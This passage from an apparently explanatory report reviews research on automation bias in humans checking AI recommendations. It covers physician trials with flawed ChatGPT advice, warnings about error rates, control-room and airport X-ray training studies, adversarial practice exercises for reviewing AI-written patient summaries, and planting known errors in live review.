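After statistical adjustment, the gap in the accuracy score was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap must have been larger in the cases with flawed advice, because the averages also include three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given flawed advice ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors. The errors could mislead only participants who read them, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

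The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), required every physician to complete the training before taking part. If the same errors had lowered untrained physicians' scores by 23 points instead of 12, the course would have roughly halved the damage, but if the drop had also been 12 points, it would have achieved nothing. The trial does show that physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice after a fairly thorough course, even with more than 12 minutes per case and no obligation to use the AI.

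Medical schools are beginning to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then did an exercise with a chatbot. It notes that there is still little research on automation bias at this stage of training.

### Warnings that the system errs

A warning is much cheaper than a course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the effect of warnings directly in three experiments in which people played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. A label above each picture gave the answer of a simulated AI, which was wrong for 10 of the 60 pictures. All its errors were on pictures with a close split between the colours (60% to 40%). The participants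 then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

In the first experiment, one group of students read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. In the other two experiments, the warned groups got no figure but read that AI systems can reduce human error, are not infallible, and can be biased or make wrong recommendations. The unwarned groups read only the part about reducing human error.

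| Experiment | Message | Errors on the pictures the AI got wrong | Errors on the same kind of picture after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

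The second experiment is good evidence that instruction can make a difference. Warned participants followed far fewer wrong recommendations without becoming more suspicious of correct ones. On equally difficult pictures where the AI was right, both groups gave the wrong answer about 6% of the time. Warned participants were therefore better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, not just more willing to reject them. The warning probably worked because anyone who looked closely could see which colour was in the majority, so it only had to make people look. It would probably help less with errors that are hard to see even when people look closely.

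The third experiment repeated the second with new participants and added a group that never saw the AI's answers. This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of these pictures, so the AI's advice caused nearly all of the errors in the other two groups. The warning removed about 3 of the 31 percentage points that the advice added to the error rate. Combining the second and third experiments gives error rates of roughly 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the best guess is that the warning has a modest benefit.

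Vicente and Matute also conclude that the warning in the third experiment kept people from repeating the AI's errors once the AI was off. They base this on the finding that the unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly when compared directly, so this conclusion needs another test.

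The evidence is also weak on whether to tell reviewers the AI's error rate or its accuracy rate. The group that read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than the group that read "80% correct", but the difference could easily be due to chance. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that both wordings made people less willing to accept an AI's advice, with no difference between them. Stating the error rate takes no extra work, so it is a sensible choice even without proof that it works better.

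Knowing the error rate doesn't by itself stop people from following wrong recommendations. In the first experiment, the students who had been given no figure estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true rate of 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, yet they had followed more wrong recommendations than the other groups.

None of the experiments tested whether a warning keeps working. The second and third took about 14 minutes, and the AI was wrong once in six pictures. A reviewer who reads a warning on Monday and then sees 500 correct recommendations has good reason to take it less seriously by Friday.

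### Telling reviewers where the system errs

The simulated AI in these experiments was weak only on pictures with a close split. Vicente and Matute didn't test a warning to check those pictures, but the formula for the best criterion shows why one should help.

Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who tries to make as few mistakes as possible checks 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. Fifteen of those errors are in the recommendations for 100 head scans of one recognisable kind, such as scans of patients with an old brain injury.

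| What the reviewer knows | Errors caught among the 100 risky scans | Errors caught among the other 900 | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of all recommendations are wrong | 6 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| 15% are wrong for the risky kind, and about 0.6% for the rest | 11 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 3 |

The reviewer is no better at reading scans but catches about 12 errors instead of 8, with hardly any more false alarms. The gain comes from requiring less evidence to flag an error where errors are common and more where errors are rare. A general warning can't achieve this because it lowers the amount of evidence required for every scan.

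In the same calculation, if a software update spreads the 20 errors evenly over all 1,000 scans and nobody tells the reviewer, they catch only about 5, fewer than if they had never learned about the weakness. Information about the weakness therefore has to be checked again after each update.

Mozannar and colleagues (2023) developed training in which users learn from examples when to trust a particular model. According to *Confirmation bias*, a study of how people judge AI answers (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the training gives users rules in ordinary language for when they can rely on the model. An organisation that wants to do the same has to compare the system's past recommendations with the right answers and find the kinds of case where it errs unusually often. It then has to describe those cases in terms that reviewers can recognise, because they can't use a pattern that exists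 only in the model's internal data. Patterns are harder to find when the system is very accurate, since 20 errors in 1,000 past cases may be too few to show one.

A newer approach marks doubtful recommendations one at a time. In a follow-up to the physicians' trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a later version of ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different developers produced the ratings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

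The traffic light probably helped more than the general statement, but the trial tested them only together. The score also covers all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from reviewers following good advice more often. The traffic light is itself an AI recommendation, so if it shows green for a wrong answer, the reviewer must contradict two systems instead of one.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

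Another routine requires reviewers to record their own judgement before the AI's answer appears. The software then compares the two, and the reviewer looks again if they differ.

In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, the radiologist catches only about 3 of the 10 bleeds that the software leaves unmarked. Judging every scan before seeing the software's marks would raise this to about 6, if these bleeds are no harder to see than others. But the radiologist would also wrongly suspect a bleed in about 14 of the unmarked scans instead of one. The benefit would disappear if they backed down whenever the software disagreed.

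People who answer before seeing the AI's advice seem less likely to back down if they know the subject well. The experts in EduPanel scored each video before seeing the AI's scores, and they rarely moved towards a planted error. The online participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study also answered first, but their questions were about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Their first answers were right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the AI, they raised the probability they gave to its answer from 53% to 81% on average.

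Whether physicians should consult the AI before or after forming their own opinion is less clear when the measure is overall accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, though physicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone. But a routine could stop many of the AI's rare errors and still hardly change overall accuracy.

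The main drawback of requiring a first judgement is that reviewers have to do the whole job unaided, so the AI no longer saves reading time. In breast screening, where a reading takes about 36 seconds, that is 10 hours per 1,000 women. For a long contract or a complicated scan, the extra time may remove the reason for buying the system. An organisation could reduce the extra work by requiring a first judgement only for the kinds of case where the system is known to err, or by asking for a single answer, such as whether there is a bleed, instead of a full report.

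### Looking for evidence against the answer

People who already believe an answer tend to notice what supports it and overlook what doesn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An old remedy is to make them consider the opposite. Recchia and colleagues tested a version of this with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right for three of the four questions.

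Half of the participants read the AI's argument for each of the two answers before they could question the AI. The others started questioning it immediately. Everyone had received advice on how to question it, such as asking for specific facts first and putting each possible answer to the AI as a separate true-or-false question.

Reading both arguments made people more sceptical of the AI's initial answer. The odds they gave that answer roughly tripled during the conversation, compared with about a fivefold rise among people who hadn't read the arguments. Readers were also right more often when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Over all four questions, readers were right 73% of the time and people who hadn't read the arguments 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people's accuracy improved. Accepting the AI's initial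 answer every time would have given a score of 75%.

The participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant didn't have to catch anything. In 40 others, participants got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or did both. Questioning the AI this way is a useful skill for a reviewer to learn, but it won't expose an AI that makes the same mistake however the reviewer asks.

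The second study gave people much more time and access to outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or about 16 hours in total. All of them saw the AI's answer and its reasoning, and half also got a list of points to research, written by the same AI. The list didn't help, as people with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Once again, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer, which would have scored 75%.

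The research also made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. The lists could in principle have helped, because subject experts judged that each list for a wrong answer contained at least one point likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But often fewer than half of the points were helpful in this way, and a non-expert can't easily tell which ones are.

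Reading the AI's explanation is an even weaker check, because the explanation comes from the system under review. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. A better routine is to ask what the case would look like if the AI were wrong, and then look for that in the original evidence. For a scan marked clear, this means looking in the places where a small bleed is easiest to miss. The reviewer has to know where those places are, so the routine works only for someone who knows the subject.

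### Justifying an acceptance

An organisation can also require reviewers to give a reason each time they accept a recommendation, as with the AI agents' requests discussed earlier. This makes reviewers accountable, meaning that they may have to explain their decision to somebody else. The reason should refer to the evidence, for example "no bright line along the skull in any slice", because a reviewer could write "agree with the software" without opening the scan.

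Recchia and colleagues' studies offer indirect evidence that payments and compulsory explanations may do little to improve checking. The second study recruited people in two waves. The first wave could earn an extra $100 by summarising their reasoning for every question. The second wave had to write the summaries and was offered $15 for each correct answer. Among people who didn't get the list of research points, accuracy was 74% in both waves. In the first study, a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference either. However, these were payments to strangers. Having to explain a missed bleed to a senior colleague could have a stronger effect, but neither study tested this.

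The reviewer in the first worked example accepts 935 of 1,000 recommendations, including 4 wrong ones. If justifying each acceptance takes 20 seconds, the routine adds more than five hours of work, or about 80 minutes per error even if it exposes all four. Requiring a reason only for the 100 risky scans would take about half an hour at most and cover most of the errors. It would also make reviewers less likely to start pasting in the same sentence every time.

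### Rejecting good advice

A course that makes reviewers distrust everything would reduce commission errors but lead them to reject correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and also university-educated. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

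In the trials counted, which include many where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

The cadets resisted wrong advice, but they were apparently no better than the public at using good advice. Kahn and colleagues recorded that people rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These percentages probably exaggerate how often people turned good advice down. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, and the number of trials suggests that they included trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected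 correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, may explain the cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice. That would contradict the stronger reading of Parasuraman and Manzey's claim, but the comparison can't isolate training as the cause. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. More of the cadets were men, and more had studied science or engineering. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds against 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove this difference, because each person had only five practice rounds.

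Once the analysis separated cadets from the public, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This is evidence against AI lessons as the explanation. Knowledge of the aircraft may have mattered more.

The cadets did respond to information about reliability. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the public made almost no distinction. The label did not help the cadets in this experiment because the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of it. In real work, where a well-tested system should be right more often, relying more on well-tested systems would help reviewers reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. West Point could check whether its lessons teach this habit by randomly assigning half of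 a class to take the aircraft test before the lessons and half to take it afterwards.

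## Practising on wrong recommendations before live work

People who see a wrong recommendation in training check later recommendations more thoroughly than people who have only heard that errors happen, and they seem less likely to follow a wrong one. In the largest experiment described below, 5% of those who had already seen the system fail followed a later false diagnosis, compared with 20% of those who had not. But practice on one kind of failure did not help with another kind, and the experiments tracked people for only a few hours.

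These experiments were published between 2008 and 2012 and used a scripted diagnostic aid in a simulated control room. The task resembles reviewing AI recommendations, but the aid was much simpler than a current AI system, and participants could find its errors by checking carefully. The evidence on months of practice comes from airport screeners, who searched X-ray images without any recommendation to check.

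### What a failure can teach

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to summarise patients' records, and a doctor checks each summary before it goes into the admission notes. An instructor can tell the doctor that the summaries sometimes leave out an allergy, but the doctor learns more by working through a faulty summary and finding the missing penicillin allergy on page 14 of an old letter. They then know where the missing fact was and that the faulty summary read as smoothly as a correct one. They probably expect more errors than before. They have also practised overruling the software, which may feel awkward the first time.

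Seeing examples of errors should help reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones (a higher d′), and expecting more errors should make them readier to reject (a lower criterion). Practising the rejection itself probably also lowers the criterion, because people reject less when it takes effort. Beck and colleagues found this when people had to type corrections. A warning can change what reviewers expect without showing them what an error looks like.

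Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts as well as novices become complacent and that "simple practice" doesn't overcome it. More hours with a system that is nearly always right mostly give people more evidence that checking wastes time. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had hands-on practice, but wrong advice still misled them.

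### Hearing about failures and meeting them

The first direct test was a laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). Twenty-four people supervised a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the cause and suggested what to do. Participants could check the diagnosis against system readings before acting. Some encountered rare false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid might fail.

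In the later test, people who had seen false diagnoses during practice checked significantly more of the information needed to verify the aid's answers. They still did not check all of it, so practice reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), five of the 24 participants (21%) followed the aid when it gave a false diagnosis in the test. Those five had generally been checking less, but five errors are too few to show that practice prevented any. If the two groups were the same size, a split of four errors to one could easily be chance, and only five to none would have passed the usual test of statistical significance.

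The small sample of 24 matters less for the result on checking, because each person checked a series of diagnoses, which makes their average fairly stable. But each person had only one chance to make a commission error by following the false diagnosis. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that experiencing failures makes people check more thoroughly soon afterwards, but very weak evidence on whether it reduces commission errors.

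### The first wrong answer after a correct run

Manzey and colleagues then ran two larger experiments with a newer version of the simulation. In one, 14 engineering students diagnosed every fault themselves and 42 had an aid. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a false diagnosis. Although the experimenters had warned the students to check the aid's answers, 18 of the 42 followed the false diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

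The students with the aid had not lost the skill of finding faults. When the experimenters switched the aid off soon afterwards, the students diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had before using it. They did worse when the aid gave a wrong answer than when they had no answer from it.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. But students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who followed the aid spent no longer on each reading than they had when it was right, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing".

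The other experiment tested whether an earlier failure would help. All 88 students used an aid that could also carry out the repair by itself. For half of them, the aid gave a false diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a false one.

| Earlier failure? | Followed the false diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones | Total |
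|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This is the best evidence that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors as well as increasing checking. The gap of 16 percentage points means the early failure prevented the later error in about one person in six. But the gap is based on only 11 errors in total, and an exact test, which suits such small numbers, shows that chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in twenty.

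The experiment did not show that people follow more wrong answers after a longer run of correct ones. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, trust in it rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but they didn't check less. Fewer of them followed the false diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, though the difference is small enough to be chance. In the experiment with 56 students, those with an aid gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, and still opened about 94% of the necessary ones. That looks more like learning to check efficiently than complacency.

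Twenty correct diagnoses over two hours are a poor substitute for months of working with a reliable system, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects normally take months or years to develop. Research on rare targets still gives good reason to expect reviewers to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer than in this experiment.

### Better discrimination or less trust

A trainee who leaves an exercise believing that the system is usually wrong will catch more errors but also reject more correct recommendations. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 might check 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, while trying to make as few mistakes as possible.

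| Effect of the exercise | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct recommendations rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| The reviewer now expects half of the recommendations to be wrong | 18 | 104 |
| The reviewer tells them apart better (d′ of 3) and knows that errors are rare | 12 | 3 |

A reviewer who catches more errors only because practice made them suspicious will probably lose some of that gain in live work, as they see hundreds of correct recommendations and learn that errors are rare. Skill at recognising errors doesn't depend on overestimating how common they are.

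In the experiment with 88 students, a loss of trust doesn't seem to fully explain why those who met an early failure checked more. Their trust dropped sharply after the failure and recovered slowly over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not fall back as trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for the other students, and did not take significantly longer to decide. Since the readings settled whether a diagnosis was right, better checking should have exposed wrong diagnoses without leading students to reject correct ones. However, Manzey and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this experiment, so we can't calculate whether d′ improved.

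It is also uncertain how long the benefit lasts. Manzey and colleagues argue that it persists, because the extra checking continued to the end of the session. The error counts fit that claim less well. After 5 correct diagnoses, there were six errors without the early failure and none with it, but after 20 there were three without it and two with it. The protection may have worn off within two hours, or the small groups may have varied by chance. Either way, an organisation can't tell from these results whether an exercise will still help two months later.

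More checking also isn't enough if people don't take in what they see. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to the final false diagnosis, and asked what they had checked and seen. Of the 11 who followed the diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, which fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't clearly say why.

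An exercise that only teaches people to open the right page would therefore not have addressed 5 of these 11 errors. Trainees also need to practise stating what the evidence shows and comparing it with the recommendation.

### Failures that nobody practised

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested another 24 engineering students, one of whom they had to exclude. They found that practice did not carry over to a different kind of failure. This time the failures in training were missed alarms. For half of the students, the aid gave no alarm during two of the ten faults. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and an experimenter told them how they had done, so they knew about the two misses. The other students trained with an aid that detected all ten faults, and were told only that it might fail.

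The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed another, and then gave a false diagnosis.

| | Had met missed alarms in training | Had only heard about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

Practice made a large difference to the first omission error but almost none to the second, because by then the untrained students had learned from a missed alarm in the test itself. This suggests that such practice moves the reviewer's first failure into training, where it harms nobody. That modest benefit could still be very valuable to a hospital.

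The two groups followed the false diagnosis in almost equal proportions, 74% overall. Students who had practised on missed alarms watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. All the students had also experienced two missed alarms during the test, the second immediately before the false diagnosis, but even this recent experience of one kind of failure apparently didn't make them suspicious of the other.

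The experiment had 23 students, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. But Bahner and colleagues also describe the reverse result, from a 2006 conference paper that is probably an early report of the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. Practice on false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more, but did not make them watch more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a person who distrusts only the unreliable part of a system can keep using the rest. They recommend that training include failures of every function people rely on.

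For AI summaries, the equivalent would be a reviewer who practises on invented facts and then overlooks missing ones. Practice might carry over more than it did in the simulation, because a summary is a single piece of text, while the simulation's alarm and diagnosis were clearly separate functions. It might also carry over less, because doctors have to check different documents to find different gaps. Until someone measures this, it is safer to assume that reviewers learn to catch only the kinds of failure they practise on.

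### Months of practice on airport X-rays

Airport training gives a better idea of what prolonged practice can do. In *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, Koller, Drury and Schwaninger compared 98 working screeners who had used the X-Ray Tutor training program for six months with 95 who had not. The program shows bags with and without threats and adapts to each screener. It begins with threats in easy views, then turns them to harder angles, puts them in fuller bags and covers more of each threat with other objects. It pairs threats with different bags each time so that screeners can't just memorise the images.

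All the screeners then took a test of 256 images, in which each bag appeared once with a threat and once without. The trained group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms, so they had become better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, not just more suspicious.

The gain was largest for home-made bombs and smallest for knives, where the hit rate did not reliably change. Most people already know what a knife looks like, but few have seen the parts of a bomb on an X-ray. For every kind of threat, practice also affected the time screeners took to recognise an object and decide. It affected search time only for bombs and a mixed group of other threats. Practice seems to have helped mainly by teaching screeners what threats look like.

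Koller and colleagues don't say that they assigned screeners to training at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The test was also part of the training program and looked the same as the exercises, so the trained screeners had the advantage of being familiar with it.

More practice appears to help, with diminishing returns. In *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues tested 200 screeners at five European sites who had trained for different numbers of hours. Screeners with more training had a higher d′, which had a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of training hours. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 20 hours is associated with the same difference in d′ as going from 20 to 40. The correlation doesn't show that training caused the difference, because keen or talented screeners may choose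 to train more.

Practice reduced some difficulties in spotting threats more than others. Threats were much harder to detect at unusual angles or behind other objects, whereas the size of the bag hardly mattered. Training hours made the most difference for unfamiliar kinds of threat and awkward angles. A screener can learn, for example, what a gun looks like from the end. Practice can't make visible the part of a gun that lies behind a laptop, and Schwaninger and colleagues don't single out overlapping objects as a difficulty that shrinks with training. Overlap had the largest effect of all in an analysis that took training hours into account.

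The same limit should apply to AI review. Doctors can learn to recognise an allergy in unusual wording, but not to find one that appears only in another hospital's records, which they can't open. If many errors are like that, the hospital has to change which records doctors can see.

### Building an exercise: the missing allergy

Adversarial practice uses cases chosen or built to mislead the reviewer. The following procedure draws on the X-ray program and the control-room experiments, but nobody in those studies tested it as a whole or used it with AI summaries.

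The hospital should start with real failures of its own system, because invented ones may look nothing like them. Summaries that doctors have corrected are the easiest to find, but they include only errors that somebody caught. To find errors that doctors missed, someone has to compare a random sample of accepted summaries with the full records. Incident reports will add a few cases with serious consequences. Each case needs an agreed right answer before any trainee sees it, and the hospital should remove whatever could identify the patient.

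The next step is to sort the failures by what a reviewer would have to do to catch them. A reviewer catches a missing allergy by searching the record for something the summary doesn't mention, an invented allergy by checking a statement against its source, and a drug the patient stopped taking last year by comparing dates. If the failures were sorted by medical topic instead, a trainee could practise on ten invented facts about ten different diseases without once searching for an omission.

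Every wrong summary then needs a similar correct one. Otherwise trainees can score well by rejecting anything that involves an allergy, and nobody can measure their false alarm rate. For a patient about to receive a penicillin antibiotic, a set of cases might look like this:

| What the summary says about allergies | What the record contains | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Penicillin allergy" on the front page | Reject |
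| Nothing | "Facial swelling after co-amoxiclav" on page 14 of a letter | Reject |
| "Penicillin allergy" | The same letter | Accept |
| Nothing | A rash after penicillin in childhood, then a later clinic letter ruling out an allergy | Accept |

The second case is harder than the first because the allergy is further from the front page and the doctor has to know that co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin. Doctors who have learned to reject a summary as soon as they find the word "penicillin" next to "rash" will get the fourth case wrong. The other details in each summary should be accurate, since a real summary with a missing allergy may be otherwise correct.

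Trainees should begin with easier cases and move on to harder ones when they both catch the errors and accept the correct summaries. Changing one difficulty at a time, such as the wording or where the allergy is recorded, shows which one causes their mistakes. The hospital can also put the same kind of error into different records, so that trainees can't rely on remembering that the woman with the broken hip has the allergy.

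The proportion of wrong summaries has to balance practice time against realism. If 2% were wrong, as might be the case in live work, a trainee would have to read 1,000 summaries to see 20 errors, which would take more than 33 hours at two minutes each. If a quarter were wrong, it would take 80 summaries and less than three hours, but trainees may then expect errors to be as frequent in live work. The instructor should keep the proportion secret and vary it between sessions, because trainees can work out a fixed proportion after enough feedback. At least one session should contain a long run of correct summaries before an error, so that trainees experience being caught out. Afterwards, the instructor should tell them that errors are much rarer in live work.

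Before giving feedback, the software should ask the trainee to point to the passage they based their decision on. It can also record which documents they opened. The answer and the record together show whether a doctor who missed the allergy never opened the letter, read the line without taking it in, or understood it and trusted the summary anyway. Manzey and colleagues found all three among the students who followed the false diagnosis. The first doctor needs to learn where to look, and the second needs to slow down and compare the letter with the summary. The third may need to learn that the software can be wrong about something so basic, or that co-amoxiclav is a penicillin.

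Trainees should get feedback straight after each case, and it should show them the decisive passage. Feedback matters just as much after they reject a correct recommendation as after they miss an error, because trainees who hear only about missed errors will learn to reject more.

The final test should contain new cases without feedback, including some kinds of failure that the trainees have never practised. For instance, the hospital might train doctors on missing allergies and outdated prescriptions, but hold back summaries that attribute a relative's illness to the patient. If the doctors improve only on the practised kinds, they have learned specific errors, as Bahner and colleagues' students did, and the next round of training should include the held-back kind. If they catch more errors of every kind without rejecting more correct summaries, they have learned something general about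 checking. If they catch more errors but also reject many more correct summaries, the exercise has mainly made them suspicious.

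## Planting known errors in live work

After practising on wrong recommendations, reviewers return to live work, where almost everything is correct. An organisation can continue the practice by planting known errors among the real items. In laboratory searches, planted targets helped people find more real targets, but only of the kinds planted. Planted errors also let an organisation estimate how many errors a reviewer misses.

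The evidence comes from airport checkpoints and from laboratory studies in which people searched for letters, simulated tumours or staged threats on video. None of these studies planted errors in live review of AI recommendations, so applying their findings to that work is an extrapolation.

### How threat image projection works

The hit rates in the airport field studies come from threat image projection software, which has a library of pictures of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. According to Buser, airports insert these pictures into the images of 1 to 4% of passengers' bags. The screener sees what looks like a bag with a gun in it, for example, and should press a button to report a threat.

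*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback screeners get on planted images. A screener who reports a planted gun sees a message that the image was planted, and one who doesn't respond in time sees a message that they missed it. If a screener reports a threat in a bag with no planted image, a message tells them that none was planted. At the airport Buser studied, staff then inspected the bag further. After finding a planted gun, the screener had to check the same image again without it, because the bag could still contain a real threat.

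Airports plant images of threats to make threats seem more common, to train screeners and to measure how many threats they catch. These purposes can conflict. A screener who has seen the same image of a pistol six times may recognise it from memory the seventh time, so repeated use in training makes an image a poor test. Frequent planting also keeps screeners expecting threats, so the measured hit rate may be higher than it would be at a checkpoint that plants none.

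The formula for the best criterion gives a rough estimate of the effect that error frequency alone could have. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 checks 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. The organisation adds planted errors that the reviewer can't tell from real ones.

| Planted errors added | Real errors caught (of 20) | Correct recommendations rejected (of 980) |
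|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| 30 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 13 | 18 |

Thirty planted errors make up 2.9% of the items, the same rate as at Buser's airport. The reviewer's d′ is the same in every row, so the extra catches come entirely from being more willing to reject. Results with planted errors would have to be better than these figures to show that planting also taught the reviewer something.

### More real targets found, if they match the planted ones

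Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planting in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In one block they searched 250 displays without feedback, and a tenth of the displays contained a T. In another block they searched 250 such displays plus 50 extra ones with feedback. For 50 of the students, all the extra displays contained a T and were scattered among the real ones. The other 52 saw the extra displays together halfway through the block, and half of those contained a T. After each extra display with a T, a red circle showed where the T was.

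Students found more of the real Ts in the block with extra displays, and scattering those displays worked about as well as grouping them. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students took slightly longer to decide that a display had no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

The second experiment, with 160 students, tested whether the benefit extends to other targets. The students looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs, and each target appeared in a tenth of the real displays. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Detection of a letter improved a little when it made up a fifth of the planted targets and improved most when it made up all of them.

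Eye tracking in the third experiment suggests why. In it, 32 students searched displays of 24 letters, and one of the two targets made up 80% of those planted. Planting raised the hit rate on real targets from 68% to 76%, and the share of targets that students never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Students were looking in different places rather than searching more thoroughly. Their first dozen or so glances favoured letters that resembled the target planted more often, but when there was no target, they looked at about the same number of letters before giving up (16.8 with planting and 16.5 without).

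If this carries over to AI review, a doctor who often sees planted summaries that omit an allergy will look for missing allergies first, and may be no better at noticing an outdated prescription. The control-room students who practised on one kind of failure showed a similar limit.

The fourth experiment tested whether planting helps because of the feedback or because people see more targets. About half of the 81 students got no feedback, so they couldn't tell planted displays from real ones. Planting raised the hit rate on real targets from 69% to 74% overall, and the gain did not differ reliably between students who got feedback and those who didn't. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making a particular target seem more common. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't measure how common students thought the targets were.

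Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback. Students who got it found 75% of the real targets, compared with 68% for students who didn't. But these averages include the block without planted targets, in which neither group got feedback, so part of the gap may be a difference between the groups. A better reason to give feedback is that students without it missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a target that nobody notices can't make targets seem more common.

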